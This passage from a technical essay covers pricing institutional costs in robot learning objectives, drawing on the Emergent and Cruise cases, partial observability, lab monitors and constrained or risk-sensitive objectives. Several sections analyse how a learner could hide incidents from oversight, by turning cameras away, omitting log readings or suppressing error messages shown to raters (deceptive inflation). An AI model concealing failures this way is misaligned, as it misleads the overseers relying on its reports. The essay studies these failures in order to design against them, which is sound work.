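The institutional consequences were larger than anything in the tree. The government permanently ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and paused Johnson & Johnson production for more than three months. In November 2021 it terminated its own contract with Emergent, with more than $320 million still unpaid. Johnson & Johnson spent over $11 million on its response. The often-quoted total of nearly 400 million lost doses covers all the plant's quality failures up to early 2022, not just this event, and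 Emergent disputed it, as Pharmaceutical Processing World reported.

Concealment also had consequences. On February 11, 2021, before the contamination came to light, employees removed yellow "hold" tags from two containers of vaccine about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, and put them back that evening. The tags are an example of institutional state, because the liquid is the same with or without them. Three weeks after the subcommittee made this public in May 2022, Johnson & Johnson gave notice that it would end its agreement. *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) quotes a Johnson & Johnson representative as saying that the episode "signaled a shift from capability to misconduct".

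That termination does not show how much concealment cost. Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson pays $50M to resolve its ugly divorce* notes that the FDA restricted the vaccine in the same month because of rare blood clots. Emergent claimed $420 million for the broken agreement, Johnson & Johnson filed its own claim, and Johnson & Johnson eventually paid Emergent $50 million. A later, smaller payment is easier to attribute to concealment. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Brings Unusual Insider Trading Action*, Emergent agreed in January 2026 to pay $900,000 for approving its former chief executive's plan to sell shares while he allegedly knew of undisclosed manufacturing problems. Emergent neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

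### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car struck her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering review that Cruise later released found that the car had classified the collision as a side impact and therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

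The pedestrian suffered serious injuries. The crash also led Cruise to recall all 950 of its cars for a software update (ABC7 News, 2024).

Three penalties concerned what Cruise told regulators afterward, and none of them paid for the injury:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission in June 2024. Claims Journal (2024) gives the calculation: Cruise kept back details for 15 days, at $7,500 a day.
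- $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, objected that Cruise's one-day and ten-day crash reports left out the dragging.
- A $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024 for a false report, which prosecutors announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The crash and Cruise's reporting of it both contributed to the most damaging consequence. On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists grounds that included unsafe vehicle performance and misrepresented safety information. Cruise later laid off about a quarter of its workforce, according to Fortune (2024). A law firm that Cruise hired called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" that resulted from how staff dealt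 with regulators. That puts more of the blame on the reporting than the DMV's grounds do, and those grounds give no way to divide the loss between the crash and the reporting. The law firm also found no proof of intent to mislead, but ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation.

### Pricing the harm instead of the discovery

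The easiest cost data to collect are the bills that arrive after someone discovers an incident. An objective built from these bills penalizes incidents only if someone discovers them, which is the main hazard in pricing institutional costs.

Suppose staff discover only a fraction d of the brushes on the sterile line, and the objective charges $400,000 for each one they discover and nothing for the rest. The average charge per brush is then d × $400,000. Once d falls below about 5%, that average is under the break-even price and the fast path scores better again, even though the brushes contaminate as much product as before.

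The problem gets worse if the robot can influence d. It might turn a wrist camera away from the barrier, or leave an ambiguous force reading out of its log. After a brush, an action that lowers the chance of discovery by one percentage point is worth $4,000, which is 2,000 times what the fast path saves. If hiding were free and always worked, the fast path with hiding would cost $10 a transfer, against $12.40 for the careful path without it. A learner can come to hide brushes without any concept of deceit, if it happens to try such actions during training and gets better returns from them. Failure mode analysis at least adjusts in the right direction, since it gives a higher score to a failure that the checks would miss.

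The remedy is to penalize the brush when it happens, whether or not anyone finds out. Hiding it then has no advantage, provided that reporting it adds no further penalty. A separate penalty for failing to report a known contact makes reporting the better choice.

That separate penalty should not depend on discovery either. Let K be the cost that a report brings on the firm, N the penalty for hiding, and q the chance that a hidden brush comes to light. Reporting costs K, and hiding costs q(K + N) on average, so reporting is cheaper only if

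N > K(1 − q)/q.

With K at $400,000, N must exceed $400,000 if q is one half and $7.6 million if q is 5%. For comparison, Cruise's three penalties over disclosure totaled about $2.1 million. Regulators are limited to the q they can achieve, but a designer who trains in a simulator is not, because the simulator records every contact.

The designer also has to define what counts as a report. The day after the crash, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging, but its written accounts left the dragging out. According to the law firm's review, staff had meant to let the "video speak for itself". A robot that only uploads its raw logs should therefore get no credit for disclosure. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) states that a company can mislead the commission by omitting essential facts,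 even unintentionally. So the penalty should cover gaps in the recording as well as omissions from the report. If it covered only recorded contacts, the robot would gain by recording less.

### Whose costs to count

The $400,000 covers only the plant's own losses. It includes no costs to patients, even though in a fifth of cases the batch has left the plant before anyone knows about the brush.

It is reasonable to start with the firm's own costs because they come from invoices and contracts. Other people can check them, and the designer doesn't have to decide what an injury is worth. Courts and regulators are also supposed to make the firm pay for the harm it causes. To the extent that they do, the firm's costs already include that harm, and adding it separately counts it twice.

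The two cases suggest that a firm's own costs are a poor measure of the harm it causes. The utilities commission based its penalty on a daily maximum and a number of days, so the penalty would have been the same if the injury had been only a bruise. Emergent BioSolutions (2024) announced a $40 million settlement with shareholders, most of which insurers would pay. The canceled government contract cost Emergent $320 million but saved taxpayers the same amount, so for society it was a transfer, not a loss of that size. Most of a firm's own costs also arise only if the harm is discovered, so an objective built from them alone would again reward concealment.

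It is better to keep separate entries for harm to others, the firm's losses and non-disclosure, and to charge for harm to others when the physical event occurs. If a settlement compensates for harm that is already priced, the designer should count only one of the two. An entry for harm to patients does not change the original choice on the sterile line, because the careful path is already better. But the 13-second path becomes worthwhile if that harm averages more than about $711,000 per brush, or $3.6 million for each affected batch that leaves the plant. Someone at the plant has to judge whether the harm is that large, and leaving the entry out sets it at zero.

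### When a few outcomes dominate the average

Both companies lost far more than anyone would have predicted from a list of routine incidents. Suppose that 1 brush in 400 also costs the plant a contract worth $320 million, about the unpaid balance on Emergent's. The average cost of a brush then rises by $800,000 to $1.2 million, which makes the 13-second path the best of the three. But a file of 50 past incidents has an 88% chance of containing no such loss, and its average would then be around $400,000. If the file contained one, the average would be around $6.8 million.

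Costs like these have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a bill exceeds x is (m/x)^α for any x above a minimum m. Its average is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With m at $50,000, an α of 1.5 gives an average of $150,000, and an α of 1.1 gives $550,000. These two distributions are hard to tell apart from a short record. In 50 incidents, an α of 1.5 would produce one or two bills above $500,000 on average, and an α of 1.1 about four.

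A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its average cost is finite but depends heavily on how much it owns. Harm to patients has no such limit. The designer should therefore calculate the average with and without the largest plausible loss, and compare both results with the break-even price. If both are above it or both are below it, uncertainty about the largest losses does not affect the choice. For the 13-second path, one is above and the other below, so the choice depends on the largest loss, and more precise invoices for routine incidents would not resolve it.

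## Giving the value function the facts that sensors miss

Even a correct price helps only if the model's inputs show when it applies. Suppose the plant has two filling zones that look the same on camera. The plant classes one as sterile, where a brush costs $400,000 on average, and the other as ordinary, where a brush costs nothing.

### Two zones, one image

A value function that receives only images can learn only the average value across zones that look the same, as with the earlier zone that was sterile only some of the time. The action it ranks highest therefore depends on the mix of zones in the training data.

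| Path | Sterile zone | Ordinary zone | Average, 2% sterile | Average, 50% sterile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | $50.00 | $10.00 | $10.80 | $30.00 |
| Careful | $12.40 | $12.00 | $12.01 | $12.20 |

If 2% of the training transfers are in the sterile zone, the fast path looks cheaper, so the robot takes it everywhere and loses an extra $37.60 on each sterile transfer. If the designer trains on equal numbers from both zones, the careful path looks cheaper, and the robot wastes $2 on each ordinary transfer.

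No single price for a brush gives the right choice in both zones. If 2% of transfers are sterile, the choice switches when a brush costs 2 / (0.02 × 0.000099), or about $1.01 million. The robot takes the fast path in both zones below that price and the careful path in both above it.

Rewards learned from people's choices have the same limit. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) point out that two histories can end in the same observation but have different expected rewards. A reward model that receives only the current observation assigns both the same reward.

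### Institutional state as an input

The most direct remedy is to give the value function the zone's class along with the image. If 2% of transfers are sterile, this lowers the average cost from $10.80 to about $10.05 (0.02 × $12.40 + 0.98 × $10), so knowing the class saves about 75 cents a transfer.

The input should also include other facts that can move the cost of a brush across a break-even price. For example, if the plant has already condemned a batch, a brush might cost only $5,000 in paperwork, which is below the $20,200 break-even price and makes the fast path the right one. The input should include contract terms too, because the risk of losing a large contract was enough to make the 13-second path the best choice.

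It often helps to separate the chance of a brush, which depends on the path, from its cost, which depends on the institutional state. A model can learn the chance from all transfers and look up the cost in a table. With 2% sterile transfers, a model that learns the total cost directly gets one costly brush per 500,000 fast transfers, while a model of the brush rate gets one example per 10,000. A new contract then requires a new table entry instead of retraining. The split fails if the class also affects the chance of a brush, for example because operators fit an extra guard in the sterile zone.

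The robot needs the fact while it works, not only during training. Some methods give the value function extra information in training that the policy never receives. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that this information can be any extra signal about the state, and that the estimates stay unbiased if the value function also receives the history. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) had found that without the history, the value function is generally biased or not even well defined. With the extra information, the value function can evaluate actions more accurately, but a policy that receives only images still cannot act differently in the two zones.

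The record also has to be current. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for automated laboratories in which instrument readings keep a central record of the laboratory's state up to date. Software checks each experiment against this record before it starts and while it runs. The team used the design to run a real conductivity experiment in a battery laboratory. Their record mainly covers instruments and physical conditions, so a drug plant would have to add zone classes and batch status.

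*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for such laboratories, adds a confirmation step after each operation because the physical state can drift between a command and its completion. On the sterile line, the software should therefore read the zone's class just before the gripper passes the barrier. An up-to-date record can still be false, as it was when Emergent's employees removed the hold tags from two containers of vaccine.

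### Memory of past events

Some facts are visible only briefly. Suppose a heavier contact registers on the force sensor for a tenth of a second, and then every reading returns to normal. The gripper may now contaminate each batch it handles, at $200,000 a batch, until someone changes it. Changing it takes a minute and costs $60 in line time, which is clearly worthwhile after a contact and a waste otherwise. The current image and force reading are the same in both cases, so the model can distinguish them only if it keeps a record of the contact.

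The simplest kind of memory is the whole history, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Twenty transfers with two possible paths each give more than a million sequences. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that depend on a hidden state that builds up over an episode, such as a reader's changing mood. When its methods model the hidden state separately, the part of the difficulty of learning that depends on the number of states and actions grows polynomially with the length of the episode. Treating the whole history as the state makes that part grow exponentially. On the sterile line, a single flag for "contact since the last gripper change" could replace the full log, if the designer knows to keep that fact.

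Memory does not fix every problem with hidden variables. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyzes a simple control problem in which a hidden variable pushes the observed position. The best policy without memory has a control cost only 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. But a standard learner's average update leads away from that policy and reaches zero only at one whose control cost is 35% higher. The value function attributes the hidden pushes to the observed position, and overestimates by a factor of 15 how sharply value changes with position.

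In Gözel's experiments with neural networks, counting rewards over more steps before relying on the value estimate helped, but adding memory made no difference. A zone's class does not move trays, so the same error need not arise on the sterile line, but the number of steps is an easy setting to check before adding memory.

### A probability over the hidden fact

If the zone's class is missing from the record, the robot can keep a probability for each possibility, known as a belief, and update it with each observation. Zolnouri and Cayci use the standard rule:

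new b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

The sum over possible earlier states s gives the predicted probability of each state s′ after action a. The first factor weights that prediction by how likely the observation o is if s′ is the true state. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. If the hidden fact does not change, this is just Bayes' rule.

Suppose the ventilation runs at high speed during 90% of sterile transfers and 10% of ordinary ones, and the robot can measure the airflow. It starts with a 2% belief that the zone is sterile and then detects high airflow:

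P(sterile | high airflow) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.018 / 0.116 ≈ 15.5%.

This exceeds the earlier threshold of about 5%, so the robot should take the careful path, which has an expected cost of $12.06, compared with $16.21 for the fast path. After low airflow, the belief drops to about 0.2% and the fast path is better. The average cost over all transfers is $10.32, so this imperfect signal captures almost two thirds of the 75 cents.

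The result depends on the starting belief. If the designer had set it at 0.5%, high airflow would have raised it to only 4.3%, and the robot would have taken the fast path. Zolnouri and Cayci trace how errors like this pass from the model to the belief and then to a learned reward. They prove that the belief error stays bounded if (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) is less than 1, where κ_P measures how much the predictions from different states overlap and κ_Φ does the same for the observations. This condition requires the hidden state to change quickly enough for old errors to fade. If the zone changes class after 1% of transfers, κ_P is 0.02. The airflow signal gives a κ_Φ of 0.2, so the product is about 3.3 and the guarantee does not apply. The belief may still work well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

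### Adding a measurement

The robot can measure a missing fact directly instead of relying on a belief about it. A tag reader that identifies the zone is worth up to 75 cents a transfer, or up to 27 cents if the robot already uses the airflow signal. Asking a person can also supply the fact.

A learning robot may never choose to measure, though. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies tasks in which an agent must take a penalized step, such as pressing a button, to observe its rewards. Many learners explore by assuming that unfamiliar rewards are high. In one example, such an agent keeps collecting a small coin nearby because it never presses the button and so never learns that a more distant coin is worth more. On the sterile line, a $30 swab test might reveal a brush, but the learner would count the test as a pure loss, so the designer should schedule the tests.

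### Silent failures in automated laboratories

Automated laboratories offer some evidence of how well such measurements work. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the OT-2, a low-cost robot that moves liquids between small wells. The robot has no pressure sensor to confirm that a transfer worked, and a failed transfer produces no error message. The bad data go into the model that chooses the next experiments, so the failure affects those experiments too.

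One part of AEGIS uses a language model and 22 written rules to check the robot's program before a run. For example, a pipette tip that has touched a DNA sample must not enter a control well that should contain no DNA. The robot moves the same way over any well, so whether the movement is a failure depends on the well's role in the experiment. In a test on 24 programs, all five language models found all 13 planted errors. Each raised one to three false alarms with the rules and three to eight without them. Two programs from the manufacturer's tutorials had been labeled correct for the test but turned out to reuse tips wrongly.

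The other part uses a camera to monitor the pipette tip. In a test on recorded runs, it caught 23 of 36 planted failures and raised false alarms on 6 of 10 normal wells. It caught all three cases in which three quarters of the liquid stayed in the tip. It caught one of the three in which a quarter stayed, and one of six air bubbles. Setty and colleagues also tested it live, with five runs for each condition.

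| Planted failure | Liquid | Caught in default mode | Caught with every well checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not run |

In the default mode, a cheap statistical test selects which wells a vision-language model should examine. This costs an estimated $1.63 per 96-well plate, compared with $10.33 for examining every well. Examining every well helps with dyes but hardly at all with water, because the camera can barely detect clear liquid in a clear tip.

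Identical observations also occur when the robot draws no liquid. At the end of a transfer, a tip that never filled looks the same as one that emptied normally, and only an earlier frame shows the difference. Five runs are too few to tell which mode handles this better.

The robot stopped an average of 13.27 seconds after a failure. A 10-second transfer on the sterile line would be over by then, so a detector this slow could be used to hold the batch but couldn't stop the tray in time.

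*A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (Qiu, Kamrany and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the equipment before a run starts. It uses a webcam outside the robot to identify what is in each slot, then compares the result with the protocol. In a laboratory test, 95.1% of 348 identifications matched the protocol, and a check took a median of 2.10 seconds on a laptop. Of the 17 errors, 15 came from one slot, where the system confused two similar aluminum blocks and was right in only 14 of 29 frames. The equipment was in the correct place throughout the test, so the 95.1% does not measure how often the system would catch a setup mistake. The system also does not measure liquid volumes or detect failures during a run.

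Both systems check whether the physical setup or procedure is right, but they don't estimate the consequences of a mistake. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, comes a little closer to doing so. Its severity categories include "management incident" for rule breaches such as leaving a cabinet open, which gives physically harmless deviations their own label but doesn't quantify their consequences.

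### Quality records that arrive weeks later

When no sensor shows a brush, its label has to come from the plant's quality records. Joining these to the robot's log takes some preparation:

1. Give every transfer an identifier, and log its time, batch, gripper and path, along with the institutional state at that moment.
2. Mark the outcome as pending until the plant's usual reporting time has passed.
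3. When a finding arrives, match it by batch, gripper and time, and price it under the terms that applied during the transfer.
4. Keep "checked and clean" separate from "never checked".

Without the pending mark, recent transfers look safer than they are. If findings take six weeks to arrive and the team trains on the last eight weeks of data, only the oldest two weeks can contain a known brush. If the team treats the other six weeks as clean, the apparent brush cost of the fast path falls from $40 to $10.

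A finding may also show which batch was ruined but not which transfer ruined it. Suppose a ruined batch went through 500 fast and 500 careful transfers. Dividing the $400,000 loss equally charges $400 to each transfer and makes the two paths look equally risky. If the engineer knows the brush rates, they should charge about $792 to each fast transfer and about $8 to each careful one. Without those rates, the engineer can use many batches with different mixes of paths and fit each batch's loss to its numbers of fast and careful transfers.

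### Brushes that nobody discovers

The earlier warning about charging only for discovered brushes also applies to training labels, especially when the discovery rate differs between actions. Suppose two fast routes each brush the barrier once in 10,000 transfers. Staff find 80% of the brushes on route A, which passes an inspection window, but only 20% on route B. The recorded brush cost averages $32 per transfer on A and $8 on B, so the robot learns to prefer B, even though it does just as much damage there.

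Dividing each recorded cost by the discovery rate gives the correct $40 for both routes. Staff can estimate that rate by placing harmless test marks and counting how many the normal checks find, much as Setty and colleagues did with planted failures. Route B's estimate will be less reliable because it is based on a quarter as many known brushes.

If staff never find a brush on some route, there is nothing to scale up. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) gives an unobserved reward its own symbol instead of recording it as zero, and uses a learned model to estimate the missing values. The paper uses "hopeless" for problems in which rewards are never observable. For rewards that may never be observable, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* instead looks for the policy with the best worst case. On the sterile line, that would favor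 a route that staff inspect over one they do not.

### When raters see only part of an episode

Labels can also come from raters who watch recordings and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns a reward from these choices and an agent then maximizes it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when the raters see only part of each episode.

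In their model, raters form a belief about what happened and judge the episode by the return they expect under that belief. The overestimation error is the amount by which this believed return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the mistake goes the other way. Standard training maximizes the believed return, which can lead to two kinds of failure:

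- **Deceptive inflation:** compared with a reference policy, the average overestimation error is higher and so is the believed return.
- **Overjustification:** compared with a reference policy, the average underestimation error is lower and so is the true return.

Neither definition requires intent to deceive. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever training selects a policy that is not truly optimal and would reject the one that is. The proof assumes that the same events always give the rater the same view. On average, the believed return equals the true return plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher believed return than the optimal policy but a lower true return, so its overestimation error is higher, its underestimation error is lower, or both.

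In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can hide the error messages, which subtracts 1 more point if the installation fails. The rater sees only a log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the assistant may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or hidden a failure, for a return of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values that log at −2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the returns are as follows.

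| Action after the driver | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Install CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training selects the action that hides errors, a failure called deceptive inflation. It would select the open installation if the rater's suspicion exceeded 5/6 (about 83%). But too much suspicion also does harm. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, stopping is best, with a true return of 1. A rater with a suspicion of 90% values the log from stopping at −4.4, so training selects the open installation, even though its true return is −2.5. This is overjustification, because the assistant accepts a lower true return to avoid looking bad.

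Raters who watch videos from the sterile line have a similar problem. If they believe fast transfers brush the barrier less than once in 200,000 times, they will prefer the fast path. Telling them the actual rates would correct this choice between two known paths, but it wouldn't help when one of the paths is new and nobody knows its rate.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the learned reward by modeling the raters' beliefs. Standard training found the optimal policy in none of four simulated cases, and the corrected version found it in three. Even a perfect model of the raters may not be enough, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the raters' choices reveal only an average value for the two possibilities. This ambiguity explains the one failure, and they attribute one of the three successes to luck.

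Later work makes the raters' beliefs easier to model or tries to avoid modeling them. In the theoretical paper *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) represent a belief as a list of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball, and interpret the feedback as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended tasks, and instead train a monitor to examine the full record. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies actions that leave a person with less information than another available action would, as when a robot turns its camera away.

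Another approach is to wait for the outcome before asking for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulation of what the customer would experience. In a study with 200 participants, immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. But 64% of the first assistant's customers regretted their decisions, compared with 23% of the second's. Average utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, on a scale where buying an unsuitable product scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0.

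On the sterile line, raters should likewise judge a transfer after the plant's findings arrive. Unlike the buyers in the study, who always learned whether the product met their needs, a plant may miss some brushes. Ratings based on its findings therefore need the same correction for undiscovered brushes as the quality records do.

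## Choosing between a penalty, a constraint and a risk measure

Once the designer has a price for the brush and inputs that show when it applies, they can write the objective as a penalty, a constraint or a risk measure. A penalty adds the cost of each brush to the total, and the robot minimizes the average total. A constraint caps how often brushes happen. A risk measure replaces the average with a number that depends more on the worst outcomes. These options can favor different paths even with identical inputs. The comparison below uses the base example, in which the zone is always sterile and every brush costs $400,000.

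### A penalty and a limit

With a penalty of $400,000 per brush, the robot takes the careful path, which costs an average of $12.40 per transfer. The 13-second path, which results in one brush per 10 million transfers, would cost an average of $13.04.

Suppose that a customer's contract instead allows one brush per 100,000 transfers, and the designer minimizes line time within that limit. The fast path alone exceeds the limit tenfold. The careful path alone has a rate of only a tenth of the limit, which leaves room for some fast transfers. If the robot takes the fast path on a share f of transfers, it reaches the limit when

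0.0001f + 0.000001(1 − f) = 0.00001,

which gives f = 1/11, or about 9%. Compared with always taking the careful path, this mix saves 18 cents of line time per transfer and adds $3.60 of expected brush losses. The robot complies with the contract and costs the plant $15.82 a transfer instead of $12.40.

The usual way to train under a limit is to turn it into an adjustable penalty. The Lagrangian combines the two quantities:

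L = line time + λ × (brush rate − limit).

The multiplier λ is a price per brush, and it cannot be negative. The robot minimizes L for the current λ, and the training program then updates the price. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the standard update, which for this example is

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (brush rate − limit)),

where η is a step size. Starting from λ = 0, the robot takes the fast path and exceeds the limit by 9 brushes per 100,000 transfers, so λ rises. Once λ passes about $20,200, the break-even price, the careful path becomes cheaper and the robot switches. It is now 0.9 brushes per 100,000 under the limit, so λ falls, but only a tenth as fast as it rose. The multiplier ends up hovering around $20,200, with the robot on the fast path for one update in eleven.

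The 9% mix is therefore an average over training. Stopping the program at an arbitrary moment leaves the robot always taking one path or always taking the other. To get the mix in operation, the designer has to randomize the choice of path or set a fixed rota. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns that randomized policies can be hard to explain to practitioners. If a robot with a randomized policy ruined a tray on the riskier path and a manager asked why it went that way, the designer could only say that the path was chosen at random.

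The multiplier at the optimum is the constraint's shadow price, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines as the gain in the best achievable value for each unit the limit is relaxed. If the customer allowed one more brush per million transfers, the robot could take the fast path about 10,100 more times in that million and save about $20,200 of line time.

The shadow price is therefore a useful check on the limit. At $20,200, it is far below the estimated cost of $400,000 per brush, so the contract's limit is too loose to serve the plant's interests. With the 13-second path available and a limit of one brush per 2 million transfers, the shadow price would be about $1.1 million, so that limit would be stricter than the estimate justifies. Ramirez and colleagues add that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the limit is impossible to meet. This would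 happen with the original two paths and a limit of one brush per 10 million transfers.

### Why events below the limit are free

If the contract allowed one brush per 5,000 transfers, the fast path would use only half of that allowance, so λ would fall to zero and the robot would always take the fast path. The objective would then not penalize brushes, although each one would still cost the plant $400,000. The original limit has the same problem on a smaller scale, because nothing discourages the robot from using the whole allowance.

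The simplest fix is to keep the $400,000 penalty and add the limit. The robot then takes the careful path because of the penalty, and the limit matters only if prices or brush rates change.

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that standard constrained methods give no extra weight to rare catastrophes, because they satisfy their limits only on average. An average cap of $4 in brush costs per transfer permits one $400,000 loss in 100,000 transfers just as it permits a $4 loss on every transfer.

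Keeping cost separate from reward has practical advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, which has one value function for reward and another for cost. On the sterile line, the cost value function would predict brushes instead of dollars, so an engineer could compare its predictions directly with the plant's records.

### The case for constraints

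Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because they are hard to tune. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target, while the Lagrangian method hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the penalty that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient.

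This complaint is weak for the sterile line. Their coefficient had no meaning apart from the result it produced, so they could only find it by trial and error. A brush penalty is a price in dollars, which the designer can estimate before training starts. Adjusting it until the brush rate looks acceptable discards that estimate.

They also show that a penalty may be unable to reproduce the solution to the constrained problem. In their example, every coefficient gives a solution at one end of the range or the other, while the constrained solution lies in between. The sterile line behaves similarly. A penalty below about $20,200 makes every transfer fast, a penalty above it makes every transfer careful, and at exactly that price every mix costs the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a proof that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, meaning that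 the best multiplier gives the correct optimal value. That is compatible with the tie, since the optimal value doesn't determine which of the tied mixes meets the limit.

The most relevant argument from Ramirez and colleagues here concerns accountability. Someone can lower a penalty coefficient and call it tuning, but raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. If a regulator sets a maximum contamination rate, the plant may not exceed it to save line time, so an objective that trades one off against the other misrepresents the plant's obligations. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for requirements. For institutional costs, the choice depends mostly on whether someone outside the plant has set a limit.

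### VaR and CVaR

Risk measures change how the objective summarizes the possible totals. Let X be the cost of an episode and q the tail fraction, the share of worst outcomes that the measure looks at. VaR (value at risk) is the cost at the edge of that share:

VaR_q(X) = the smallest x for which P(X > x) ≤ q.

CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average cost over the worst fraction q of outcomes, by probability. If an outcome straddles the cutoff, only enough of its probability counts to bring the total to q.

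VaR, set here as the cost that at most 1% of transfers exceed, is $10 on the fast path and $12 on the careful one. Brushes happen in fewer than 1 in 100 transfers on both paths, so neither figure reflects their cost, and the fast path looks better. Raising the cost of a brush to $400 million would leave both figures unchanged.

CVaR does include the brush. On the fast path, brushes make up 1 in 100 of the worst 1% of transfers, which adds $4,000 to the $10 of line time. On the careful path, they make up 1 in 10,000 and add $40. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same answers without sorting the outcomes:

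CVaR_q(X) = min over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / q }.

*R2L* (Farhi, 2025) gives the equivalent version for rewards. The threshold t that minimizes the expression is the VaR. For the fast path, t is $10 and the average excess over it is 0.0001 × $400,000 = $40. Dividing that excess by 0.01 gives $4,000.

A smaller tail fraction can reverse the choice, although it sounds more cautious. On both paths, the worst millionth of transfers are all brushes. The measure therefore differs between the paths only by $2 of line time, even though one path has a hundred times as many brushes.

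| Objective | Fast path | Careful path | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $50.00 | $12.40 | Careful |
| VaR, worst 1% | $10 | $12 | Fast |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $4,010 | $52 | Careful |
| CVaR, worst millionth | $400,010 | $400,012 | Fast |

Grand-Clément gives a second way to calculate CVaR that explains both results. CVaR is the highest expected cost you can get by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if none can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. When q is 1%, the brush rate can rise a hundredfold, to one in 100 transfers on the fast path and one in 10,000 on the careful path. When q is one millionth, the rate can rise up to a millionfold, so both paths can brush on every transfer.

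Ignoring everything outside the tail has another drawback, "blindness to success", which Moghimi and Ku (2025) discuss in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*. They study a broader family of measures that give worse outcomes at least as much weight as better ones. The family includes CVaR and also weighted averages of the mean and CVaR, which give every outcome some weight. On the sterile line, giving the mean more than about 5% of the weight makes the careful path better again at one millionth, because the mean still reflects frequency.

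Farhi's own proposal is to maximize the probability that the return clears a threshold, such as the probability of reaching a destination on time. With a budget of $12 per transfer, the careful path stays within budget 999,999 times in a million and the fast path 999,900 times. With a budget of $11, only the fast path can stay within budget. As with VaR, the size of an overrun does not affect the objective.

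The length of an episode matters as much as the tail fraction. If the designer counts 1,000 transfers as one episode, the fast path has a 9.5% chance of at least one brush, and its VaR for the worst 1% rises to $410,000. The careful path's VaR is $12,000, so minimizing VaR now means choosing the careful path, even though the robot and the plant are unchanged.

### The entropic risk measure

The entropic risk measure doesn't cut off a tail. For costs, it is

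(1/β) × ln E[exp(βX)], with β greater than 0.

The exponential risk measure weights large costs more than proportionally, and β controls how much more. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) notes that for small β the measure is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The paper applies it to rewards instead of costs, so in its notation a negative β means caution.

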